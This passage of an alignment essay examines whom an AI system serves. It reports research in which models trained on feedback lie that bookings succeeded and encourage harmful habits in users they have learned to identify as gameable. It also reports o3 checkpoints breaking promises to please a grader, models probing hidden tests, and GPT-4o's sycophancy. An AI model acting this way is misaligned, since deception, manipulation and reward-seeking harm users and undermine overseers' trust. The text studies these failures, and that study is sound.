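Their list shows how much the phrase leaves open, but not how likely training is to produce each reading. Human writing contains many objections to brainwashing, and a model trained on it may have absorbed them along with its concept of helping someone. But the list does reveal an assumption in the earlier calculation. Giving Ana's good a weight of 0.10 was enough to protect her, as long as the assistant had little to gain by ignoring her, because we assumed it cared about Ana as she is. If it cares about some edited version of her, a larger weight gives it more reason to edit her.

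### A person whose wishes have changed

Ana wants her back to stop hurting so that she can go hiking again. Curing it is hard, and an AI may find it easier to persuade her, over many pleasant conversations, that hiking is overrated and that everybody's back hurts. If this works, she will have what she sincerely wants, even though her back still hurts.

Making the goal about Ana in particular doesn't prevent this. An assistant that maximises W(Ana, x) can't improve its score by replacing her with Ben, but it can still do so by changing her wishes to ones that are easier to satisfy.

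Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard model of sequential decisions, the Markov decision process, to cover such cases. The standard model has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function R. Their version, a dynamic reward MDP, also has a set Θ of cognitive states. Each θ in Θ stands for everything about a person that affects how they judge events, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The rule becomes

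T(s_t+1, θ_t+1 | s_t, θ_t, a_t),

so the AI's action a can change the person as well as the world. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ, and two of them can judge the same event differently.

In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. In his natural state, he rates being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown more at +100. If the AI leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state. Suppose leaving him alone scores 0, and the AI acts three times, starting with Bob in his natural state.

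| Whose judgement counts | Show him conspiracies every time | Leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 0 |

The person and the facts are the same in every row, yet the AI should influence Bob under two of these standards but not the third. Carroll and colleagues call this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no course of action is best according to all the cognitive states the person could reach. They assume that the AI knows every reward function exactly, so learning more about Bob would not resolve the ambiguity.

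Developers already choose between these standards, often without meaning to. Training a recommender system on clicks is close to judging by current wishes, since people click according to their mood. Training a language model on people's ratings of finished answers is closer to judging by later wishes. Ana's stars also reflect her later wishes, because she rates each job after the assistant could have influenced her.

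Sticking to a person's original wishes is a problem if those wishes were already distorted when the AI learned them. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist at that point, the AI will keep him one, and if he drifts back to his natural state, it will influence him again. Asking him periodically for his latest preferences may not help, since he will ask for more conspiracies. *If Anyone Builds It* describes the same danger on a larger scale, with an AI that governs humanity by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.

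A person's original wishes can even give an AI a reason to change that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet. He then hates it, which is scored as −10 for every step, but the AI keeps encouraging him.

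They compare eight standards in all, and each either leads to influence the person may not want or rules out almost everything useful. The most cautious requires every reachable version of the person to like the AI's policy π at least as much as they would like the AI doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ.

Here EU_θ is the total reward that a person in state θ would expect, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets the standard. The standard would presumably restrict a superhuman system even more, because a system that can bring Bob into more states has more versions of him to satisfy.

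A system that errs towards accepting changes could take away everything Ana cared about, and the changed Ana would not object. One that errs towards rejecting them keeps her as she was, which is also a loss. Suppose the action is a course of exercises that she rates at −100 in the first week and +100 from then on. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, but most people would want the assistant to encourage her. Carroll and colleagues make this point with other stories that fit Bob's numbers, and conclude that the formal structure alone may not be enough to identify the right standard. Their examples are deliberately tiny and show only that each standard can fail, not how often. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose wishes count when someone changes.

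### A digitised copy

A copy of Ana running on a computer has no spine. If the system treats the copy as Ana, it would count scanning her brain and running the copy as a complete cure for her back problem.

The system may be wrong about the facts that determine whether this helps Ana or kills her. If the scan destroys her brain and the copy feels nothing, Ana is dead, though the system's records list her as healthy. If the copy does feel, then someone remembers being Ana and is glad to be out of pain, but philosophers disagree about whether that person is her. If the scan left her unharmed, there would be two candidates for being Ana, and the one who was scanned would still have a bad back.

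The copy's testimony can't settle this. It has Ana's memories and habits of speech, so it will say that it is Ana and that it feels fine, whether or not it feels anything. The history of the system's concept doesn't help much either. Ana typed the messages that shaped that concept, but both candidates remember typing them.

Refusing to count copies could be just as bad. A system that counts only people with living bodies might run a thousand copies of Ana to find out which chair hurts least, deleting each one after the test. If the copies feel what she would feel, the system has caused a great deal of pain to help one person choose a chair.

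Even an AI that rightly counts copies as people can treat them badly if it thinks looking after them means leaving them alone. In the scenario Yudkowsky and Soares describe, the AI can't spare much matter for humans, so it digitises them all and leaves them unsupervised in a simulated environment. The first few to master that environment become dictators and rule everyone else until the stars die out.

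### An artificial being made to be pleased

Forging a rating doesn't satisfy any customer, but a system that cares about people could create customers who are easy to satisfy. It could write a program with a name, a personality and a few modest wishes, grant all the wishes at once, and repeat this as often as its computers allow.

If the program only acts like a person, a system that counts anything with the right behaviour uses resources to please nobody when they could have helped Ana and everyone else. The program may instead have real feelings, in which case a system that cares about minds like ours makes no factual mistake by counting it. Ana still loses, because her problem takes more resources to solve.

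Beings of this kind might well have moral claims, and a system that dismissed everything artificial could torment them without noticing. But a duty to treat them decently once they exist does not require making more of them. Under a goal that simply adds up the satisfaction of all people, creating another satisfied being counts as much as satisfying an existing one.

A system could also reach this result by reasoning about what makes someone worth serving. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treats Isaac Asimov's science fiction stories about robots as thought experiments about design. The robots in these stories follow laws that forbid them to harm human beings and require them to obey human orders. In the 1974 story "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him", a robot accepts that it should obey the people most fit to give orders, judged by mind, character and knowledge. It concludes that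 it should "disregard shape and form in judging between human beings", and that the fittest human it knows is the robot beside it. It reaches this conclusion without any tampering with its laws, by applying the standard its designers gave it for choosing among people.

### A definition drawn too narrowly or too widely

Asimov's novel *Robots and Empire* (1985) contains an early example of a concept of "human" that fits the intended people but fails when outsiders arrive. According to the Asimov Fandom wiki's *Robots and Empire*, a ship's captain, D. G. Baley, lands on the planet Solaria, which its inhabitants appear to have abandoned, and questions the overseer of an estate. She attacks him and turns out to be a robot, although the Laws of Robotics should prevent robots from harming humans. Another robot, Daneel, later infers that she recognises only those who speak with a Solarian accent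 as human. The captain sees that this definition would also endanger the Solarians, since any of them might briefly lose the accent.

Accent is a proxy feature, like Ana's typing, but the overseer uses accents to decide whom the law protects and doesn't want to hear them for their own sake. A system that cares about people can therefore still depend on a proxy to recognise them.

In *His Master's Voice*, Garrett (1962) describes a future in which nobody has managed to define "human being" for a robot. The robot that runs the highways works only because its builders told it that cars are the humans. If it had to choose, it would knock a pedestrian aside to save a car, and the narrator supposes it thinks the person who types its orders is also a car.

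The builders of a robot spaceship in Garrett's story then give up on defining a group and define one individual, the first man to give the ship an order after they switch it on. He turns out to be a double agent. They can't correct this without wiping the ship's memory, and the ship refuses to let them aboard to do it. This kind of description, which fixes the beneficiary on the first day, was harmless for Ana because it happened to pick out Ana.

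A definition can also be too narrow on purpose. Clarke notes that designers could tie "human" to skin colour, height or accent, so that the laws meant whatever the designers chose. In a passage he quotes, Asimov's robots foresee "measureless destruction" from such definitions and settle on all members of the species *Homo sapiens*. That definition is much better, but it wouldn't cover a conscious copy or the Solarians of a later Asimov novel, who have altered themselves too far to qualify.

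The harm done by a wide definition of "human" depends on what the system uses it for. If the definition only determines whom the system must not hurt, including nematodes makes the system useless for digging a garden, while excluding pedestrians kills people. If the system should maximise the satisfaction of everyone the definition covers, a wide definition is dangerous too. Suppose there are a billion nematodes for every person, and the system gives each nematode a millionth of a person's weight. Together, the nematodes still outweigh humanity by a thousand to one.

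### Whose wishes an extrapolation would include

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, was meant to avoid tying an AI to anyone's present opinions. The AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, were wiser and were more the people they wished to be, so far as those wishes agreed. Carroll and colleagues class this as a privileged reward, a single reward function that takes precedence over what Bob thinks at any moment. They object that somebody has to make a moral judgement to choose it, and that pursuing it can still push a person away from it, as Derek's ambition did.

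The proposal also needs a starting list of people whose wishes the AI will extrapolate. The AI can't ask people's wiser selves to decide who belongs on the list, because it must first choose whose wiser selves to ask.

The AI could begin with a small, uncontroversial group G, such as everyone alive on a given date, and let E(G) decide about the rest. If those people would on reflection want to protect animals, infants born the next day or conscious copies, the AI will protect them. Anyone outside G would depend on the goodwill of those inside. This approach makes the first choice of group less important, but how much less depends on how far people's considered wishes converge. If G were the Solarians, E(G) might extend protection to everybody, since wiser Solarians might be ashamed of the accent rule, or they might just want the rule enforced more reliably.

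The date on which G is fixed also matters. If G is everyone who exists when the extrapolation begins, and each member counts equally, a system could give one person about half the weight by making 8 billion copies of them beforehand. If the system had already talked Ana out of hiking, it would extrapolate from a woman who doesn't care for it. To prevent this, the developers would have to fix G, and record what its members wanted, before the system could do either of these things. They would then have to accept that the record leaves out anyone who comes later.

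### Clear cases and borderline ones

One can reply that these cases prove very little about Ana, because doubt about where a category ends need not extend to its clear members. Courts and hospitals argue about embryos and brain death without doubting that a healthy adult is a person. Clarke asks whether the notion of a human gradually blurs as people acquire artificial limbs, pacemakers and artificial lungs, but a woman with a pacemaker is plainly human. A system could likewise be certain that the 8 billion people now alive count, serve them well, and leave the question of copies and artificial beings for later.

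This is a good reply as long as the system has to take the cases as it finds them. It fails if the system can choose which cases exist and its goal rewards it for choosing cheap ones. Suppose the system gives Ana a full weight of 1 and can bring her to a satisfaction of 0.90 at a cost of 1,000 units of computing. It can also run an artificial being at a satisfaction of 1 for a single unit. The system doubts that such a being is human, and gives it a weight of only 0.01. For each unit spent, it gets

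- 0.90 / 1,000 = 0.0009 from helping Ana
- 0.01 × 1 / 1 = 0.01 from running artificial beings.

Helping the artificial beings scores about 11 times higher than helping Ana, even though the system treats her as certainly human. It would choose Ana only if it gave them a weight below 0.0009. This comparison covers only one design, and a system that searched through millions of possible beings would tend to find those whose weight it had most overestimated relative to the resources they require.

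The example depends on a goal that adds up satisfaction over everyone who exists. A system that cares only about the people alive today has no reason to create anyone, so the reply is much stronger for such a system. But the system could still turn a clear case into a borderline one. Ana would welcome an implant that repaired a disc in her spine. She might then agree to a second that dulled the remaining pain, and to a third that kept her from worrying about it. Later implants might manage her moods and then her wishes. Even if each change is small and she consents to all of them, the system could end up serving someone whose connection to Ana is as doubtful as the copy's.

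## How present systems tell whom they are serving

No present language model can scan Ana's brain or create easily pleased customers, so nobody can observe whether one would count a copy of her as Ana. But these models already have to tell more ordinary parties apart. Suppose the physiotherapy clinic builds its booking assistant on a language model, a neural network that has learned to predict text and then to answer requests. The clinic writes standing instructions in what developers call the system message, and patients type user messages. The model's developer trained it using scores that a grader, either a person or a program, gave its answers. Researchers can give these parties different wishes and record whose wishes the model follows.

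### The clinic's instructions and the patient's

Developers generally intend the system message to take priority over the user's message. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does. They combined 100 ordinary writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory formatting rules, and made two test cases from each combination by swapping which rule went in the system message, for 1,200 in total. In one case, the system message asks for at least 10 sentences, while the user asks for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than 5. A program can check which rule the model obeyed without judging the post's quality.

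The six models, all from 2024, obeyed a single rule between 74.8% and 90.8% of the time when nothing conflicted with it. When the user's rule conflicted with the one in the system message, the models' average rates of obeying only the system's rule ranged from 9.6% to 45.8%. Larger models were not reliably better, as GPT-4o averaged 40.8% and the smaller GPT-4o-mini averaged 45.8%. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message helped somewhat, and the best result was 63.8%, for GPT-4o on short prompts. The results were also affected by all six models' tendency to use lower case rather than capitals and to write more sentences rather than fewer, whether the system message or the user asked for it.

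For the final version of *Control Illusion* (2026), Geng and colleagues put both rules in the user message and attributed them to people or sources of different standing. They set a CEO against an intern, a paper in *Nature* against a personal blog, and 90% of surveyed experts against a minority. The table gives the percentage of responses that followed the rule from the higher-standing source, counting only responses that obeyed exactly one rule.

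| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 77.8 |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social rank, which models learn from their initial training text, influences them more than the labels "system" and "user" do. Their results only partly support this. Each rule had the senior position in half the cases, so a model that ignored rank should follow the senior side about 50% of the time. By that standard, Qwen-7B was far from ignoring the labels, since it followed the user about six times out of seven, possibly because the user message also contained the task. Attributing a rule to the CEO hardly affected Qwen-7B, and Claude followed the intern more often than the CEO. Only the majority of experts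 made all three models clearly favour the senior side.

A clinic using one of these models could not count on its standing instructions, because a patient who mentioned that nine out of ten physiotherapists prefer short answers might affect the length of the replies more than the clinic did. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* adds that models infer who is speaking from how a text sounds and not from its label. This makes their concept of whom they serve even looser than "whoever types in the instruction box".

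Later work suggests that the result depends on the model. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues) tested eight models on 41 pairs of conflicting rules and compared each result with a control in which both rules came through the same channel. Some models treated the system channel as a sign of authority, others followed the system message less than the control predicted, and for a third group the channel made little difference. *Who is In Charge?* examines how models represent such conflicts internally, and whether intervening on those representations could restore adherence to the system message without retraining.

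Geng and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by labelling the rules "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and telling the models which should win. With this guidance in the user message, Claude's rate of obeying the senior rule rose from 20.3% to 77.7%, and Qwen-7B's from 10.1% to 53.7%. The guidance worked no better in the system message. So the models could follow a clear statement about priority, even when it didn't come from the party with priority. Training a small Llama model on four kinds of conflict and testing it on the other two gave uneven gains, but Geng and colleagues describe this as a minimal attempt and think that more extensive training could do better.

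These experiments use single exchanges about capital letters and word counts, where nobody's welfare is at stake. A model that ignores the clinic's wish for long answers might still refuse to read out another patient's records. The experiments show that the role-holder concept was weak in these models, at least for small matters, but not what goal, if any, the models had instead.

### Users whose favourite colour is red

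A model can also learn to distinguish between users when nobody intends it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users. Another language model played the users and scored each reply from 1 to 10. In each of several rounds, the researchers trained the model on the top sixteenth of conversations as if users had given them a thumbs-up, and on the bottom sixteenth as if users had given them a thumbs-down.

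In one setting, the model had to book flights, hotels or events with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure but tended to give low ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement.

Most real users would presumably not reward harmful replies, so Williams and colleagues made only some users "gameable", meaning they rated such replies highly. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character. It encouraged these users' habits and gave everyone else sensible advice.

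The descriptions called these users gullible or dependent, which made them easy to identify. In a follow-up, half the users were gameable, and the descriptions differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to treat the two groups differently even faster than before. In another version, nothing in the opening message separated the groups, so the model could distinguish them only through conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

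A person's favourite colour has nothing to do with whether they should stop gambling, but it affected the model's replies because it predicted who would approve of what. This fits the approver concept from Ana's case very well, but the model could instead have learned to help people in general, with an exception for those who like red. Both explanations predict the same replies in training.

The ratings came from the users the model was supposed to help, not from someone like a thief who had taken over an account. But some ratings were wrong, like Ana's five stars for the bad chair. So the study shows that feedback can teach a model to seek someone's approval at the expense of their good. It gives less reason to think this would happen if the ratings were accurate.

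The model's stated reasoning did not settle what it was aiming at. Williams and colleagues let it reason in a private scratchpad before answering, and it nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user. The pattern of replies suggests that it was aiming at the user's rating, though someone who read only the scratchpad might conclude that the goal was the user's welfare. The researchers warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

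The countermeasures tested had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total, did not greatly reduce harm in the therapy setting. When another model filtered out conversations it judged harmful, the booking model stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from making them. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often changed little after the training, and did not change at all when 2% of users were gameable. Models from Google's Gemma-2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned the harmful behaviour.

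All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems. They wanted to know whether this behaviour could emerge, not how often it would.

### An update that users liked

A milder case involving real users soon followed. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system message late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

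OpenAI first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison 2025). In a fuller account, it said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, the episode can't show how much the ratings contributed.

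Knowing what OpenAI's pre-release tests measured would not have reassured Ana's company. Most of the automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead because users had responded well. It had trained the model partly on approval and then relied partly on approval to judge whether the training had worked, so this check could hardly correct the effects of that training.

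The incident is good evidence that what people approve of can differ from what is good for them, even in a major product. It is weaker evidence about whom the model took itself to be serving, because the same users typed the requests, gave the ratings and suffered the consequences. The model need not have mistaken one person for another. In the earlier notation, the problem may have been entirely in W, the measure of how well things go for someone, and not in p, the person.

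### When the grader and the developer disagree

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whose wishes a model acts on. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Good behaviour alone can't distinguish such a model from one that aims to do what its developers intend, so the researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what the models believed.

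The researchers first had a language model write thousands of documents, such as company memos, news articles and training manuals, set in two versions of an imaginary world. In one version, an OpenAI grader prefers lists in the programming language Python to be written with a comprehension, while users prefer a for-loop. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set of documents, using about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per copy. They then gave both copies coding tasks and counted how often each used comprehensions.

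Write f for using comprehensions and ¬f for using for-loops. R(G_f, D_¬f) is the rate of comprehensions in the copy that believes the grader G wants them and the other party D doesn't. The basic measure is

R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f).

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues mostly report the gap in log-odds instead, where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)), because a rate already close to 0 or 1 has little room to move.

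To show whom a model is serving, the documents have to describe both the grader's wishes and the users'. If they described only the grader's, a model that aimed to please users might infer that users wanted the same thing. This happened in early trials, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would endorse the law, and started using comprehensions.

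Second, the documents are part of training rather than the prompt. When researchers tell a model in the prompt what the grader wants, it may suspect a test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted code in the user's style. This could be loyalty to the user, but it could equally be an attempt to satisfy whoever was running the test.

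To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published. They trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time.

They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Which side they took in conflicts between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed little by comparison.

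Choosing a style of code is harmless, so the researchers also tested a choice that matters more. The model promises a supervisor to be honest, and later can complete its task only by breaking that promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers completing the task.

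| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise when the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and by about 68 for the late one. In both conditions, the late checkpoint mostly did what it thought the grader would reward, and its reasoning often mentioned the choice explicitly. It usually kept its promise when it believed that the leadership wanted the task completed and the grader would reward honesty, so it was not simply set on completing tasks.

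Of the studies here, this one gives the strongest evidence for a reward-giver concept, but it has limitations. The checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released. The effect on coding style varied between evaluations, and the models didn't always recall the planted beliefs while working. Højmark and colleagues can't rule out an unnoticed difference between the documents that favoured one party. They also don't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval as an end in itself from one that seeks it for another reason, such as avoiding further changes to its goals.

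The method is also limited because "users" in the documents means the worldwide community of programmers who work with AI assistants. A model that sided with this community against the grader would pass the test but might still serve whoever had logged in with Ana's password. However, the method could distinguish the reward-giver from people in general, which the months of good service to Ana could not do.

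Training that rewards cheating seems to make a model shift further towards the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on programming tests to get more reward. It shifted by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

### What models write, and what they leave out

Reading what models write as they reason probably won't reveal every case of reward-seeking. On evaluations designed to bring out this behavior, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

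Højmark and colleagues review similar evidence from other models. Early in training, versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check. Anthropic's monitor of the network's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training, which suggests that the representation was influencing what the model did. When the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests.

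*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that frontier models only very rarely said they were being evaluated, but suggests that they are likely sometimes aware of it without saying so. This finding is consistent with the 30–32% for o3, because a model can think about what will score well without wondering whether the situation is real, and the o3 evaluations were meant to make o3 think about scores.

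Researchers can also ask models directly what they prefer. *Utility Engineering* (2025) presents models with many choices and tests whether a consistent utility function could account for their answers. It reports that models' values become more coherent as their capabilities grow. Questions about different people's welfare could reveal whom a model ranks higher.

But Ana's company needs to know more than whether the assistant's ranking is coherent. In a questionnaire, the assistant might always prefer Ana's recovery to Ben getting a table at a restaurant, because the question names Ana. At work, nobody tells it which of the people it could be dealing with is Ana. A model imitating a person with settled opinions would also answer consistently, even if something else directed its choices outside the questionnaire. The results are evidence that models don't pick answers at random, but they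 don't show that the ranking governs what a model does for a customer.

### Confusion or a concept built on proxies

On one reading, these failures are mostly confusion about who is who, which better training may fix. Plain labels raised obedience a great deal in Geng and colleagues' experiment, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that some models treat the system channel as a sign of authority. GPT-4o did much better when it openly acknowledged a conflict, which it did in 12% of its responses. In those responses it followed only the user's rule 0.7% of the time, though it often followed neither rule. Flattery may be a similar case, in which OpenAI gave the wrong signal too much weight and could change that weighting.

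On the other reading, the failures are early signs that models' goals rest on proxy features. Yudkowsky and Soares argue this in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that ChatGPT has fed some users' delusions during long conversations, even though it will say, when asked, that doing so is harmful. They suggest it might be pursuing a particular kind of user satisfaction or an upbeat cadence in users' replies, but they think a mixture too peculiar for anyone to guess is more likely.

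They also mention that the model may have trouble using what it knows after six hours of conversation, an explanation that would fit the first reading. They call language models noisy evidence because developers train them to imitate people and seem friendly. Some of their other examples, such as models that claim to be hungry, show that models are strange but don't show whose wishes they follow.

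Both readings may be partly right, since a model could be confused about whether the clinic outranks a patient but clear about what its grader rewards. The formatting experiments seem to fit the first reading better, while the late o3 checkpoint seems to fit the second. The checkpoint's behaviour depended heavily on what the grader would reward, it often reasoned openly about the conflict, and the dependence grew with training. If it had only been confused about the parties, more training would probably have reduced the problem, unless the training was causing the confusion.

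What would separate the readings is how a model behaves once it has correctly worked out who is who. Suppose a thief uses Ana's account in many trials, and let e be the fraction in which the assistant fails to recognise that he isn't Ana. It serves him in a fraction a of those trials, and in a fraction b of the trials in which it does recognise him. Overall, it serves him at the rate

e × a + (1 − e) × b.

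A confused assistant with e = 0.30, a = 0.90 and b = 0 serves the thief in 27% of trials. A second assistant, whose goal rests partly on the text, also serves him in 27%, but it does so equally often whether or not it recognises him, so a and b are both 0.27. The company can't use the overall rate to tell them apart. If better training reduces e to 0.02, the confused assistant's rate falls to 1.8%, while the other's stays at 27%.

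So the company should look at b, and at whether it shrinks as models get better at recognising people. None of the studies above measures b for a change of customer. GPT-4o's 0.7% is perhaps the closest result to a low b, but a model that mentions a conflict may differ in other ways from one that doesn't. The late o3 checkpoint's 87% is closer to a high b, where the grader takes the thief's role.

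Measuring b properly is hard because a model may correctly identify someone when asked and then not use that information while it works. The researchers would need evidence, perhaps from its internal activity, that it had recognised the thief when it acted. The model might also refuse to serve him only because it thinks the grader would want it to.

Højmark and colleagues' method could deal with the second difficulty. One copy of the assistant would learn from documents that a group of accounts still belongs to the original customers, and another copy would learn that strangers have taken over those accounts. Both would also learn that the grader rewards carrying out any request. If the second copy believed all this and still turned the strangers away, neither the grader's approval nor the text in the box could easily explain its refusal. If it instead served the strangers as willingly as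 the first copy served the customers, confusion about who they were could not explain its behavior.

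## Whether knowing who people are leads to caring about them

A superhuman system would presumably know that the thief is not Ana, that a forged star rating doesn't show that a customer is satisfied, and that a program that sounds cheerful may feel nothing. So the failures described so far can look like mistakes only a stupid machine would make.

An assistant that scores its plans by Ana's ratings can correctly say that a forged five-star rating wouldn't help her, and still forge one as soon as it can do so without risk to itself. A better world model wouldn't change this, because the forgery doesn't result from a factual mistake.

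The objection therefore works only if knowledge and goals are linked in some way. Perhaps no competent mind could have such a goal, or perhaps training tends to build goals from the best concepts a network already has. The first idea was central to an argument in 2006.

### Tiny smiling faces

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison started this discussion with a proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He rejected Asimov's laws for robots because laws are always ambiguous, and he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted machines to love people instead. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire this ability into more intelligent machines, and human happiness would reinforce the behaviour that produced it. Hibbard took as his model a mother who values each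 of her children, and warned against maximising average happiness, which might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people.

Yudkowsky used this proposal as an example of technical failure in a draft book chapter in 2006. If an AI with these values had enough power, he asked, would it tile the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces? The chapter also told a story about a neural network that the US Army had trained to spot camouflaged tanks. All the tank photos came from cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise cloudy days. (Yudkowsky later said he had never traced the story to a source.)

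In an email of 5 June 2006, headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard objected that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build recognition that was better than a human's and would "certainly not be fooled" by such pictures. He had also revised the design in 2004. One set of learning processes would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, reinforced by agreement from the humans it currently recognised. A second set would shape the machine's behaviour, using the first set's definition of happiness.

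Yudkowsky answered the next day that a galaxy-sized network would have learned the same thing from the same tank photos. An AI doesn't review its own code and reject it if it seems wrong, because the AI is the code. Early on, it can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody corrects it for counting them as smiles. By the time it can make them, they far outnumber the people who frown at them.

On 7 June, Hibbard asked whether this was supposed to be a failure of intelligence or of friendliness. He argued that the tank network was unintelligent, while the smiley-face AI had to be brilliant in general but absurdly stupid about faces. In a summary of the debate, he called these "obvious contradictory assumptions". He asked Yudkowsky to test a stronger design that recognised people as accurately as any human, kept relearning as people changed and treated death as the greatest unhappiness.

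Yudkowsky stated his position most clearly in his reply of 12 June. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiling human from a smiley face, since that only takes noticing that two inputs differ, but classifying them is a different problem. Suppose the training examples are three smiles, marked plus, and various dogs, cats, boats and cars, marked minus. The AI later encounters more smiles, some galaxies and some molecular smiley faces. It could put the smiley faces with the smiles or with the dogs, and both groupings fit every training example. Extra computing power doesn't help it choose the grouping its designers intended.

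Hibbard accepted on 15 June that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than "recognize". His best argument followed: people could hardly understand one another if they didn't broadly agree on classifications, so there is a consensus to learn. He argued that an AI reinforced for agreeing with people will learn that consensus, and that people overwhelmingly agree a molecular smiley face is not a human.

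Two years later, in *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky supposed that the AI had learned a concept covering exactly the expressions Hibbard would call smiles. It would seem to behave well while it was weak, because it could produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it had its own nanotechnology, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. He argued that the 2004 design would fail similarly, by mass-producing things that its concepts didn't distinguish from programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

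### What the exchange settled

Hibbard was right that no competent superintelligence would mistake a smiley face for a person. He was also right that feedback can teach an AI a classification people agree on, at least in cases where people can give that feedback.

His two-part design is harder to defeat than it may look. Suppose a new kind of being joins the group of recognised humans only if most current members agree. A system that tried to count a trillion easily pleased programs as people would first have to convince several billion humans who can see that they are programs, because the programs couldn't vote themselves in. But agreement reinforces the system, so it might also forge the votes or change the voters.

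Yudkowsky's argument about classification shows only that the examples fit more than one interpretation, just as Ana's ratings fit both Ana and the text she types. His later argument about smiles doesn't depend on how the AI chooses between interpretations. A smile is only a sign of happiness, so an AI can have a perfect concept of a smile and still have the wrong goal.

Hibbard came to a similar view by another route. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he acknowledged that an AI built to value people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. The AI would do this even though it knew who the people were. Hibbard still thought the smiley-face argument was mistaken, but called it moot now that he had admitted the real error.

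Richard Loosemore defends a stronger version of Hibbard's complaint. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he argues that the AIs in such scenarios are logically incoherent. He thinks that if anyone did build one, it would most likely detect the incoherence and modify itself to become more stable and probably safer.

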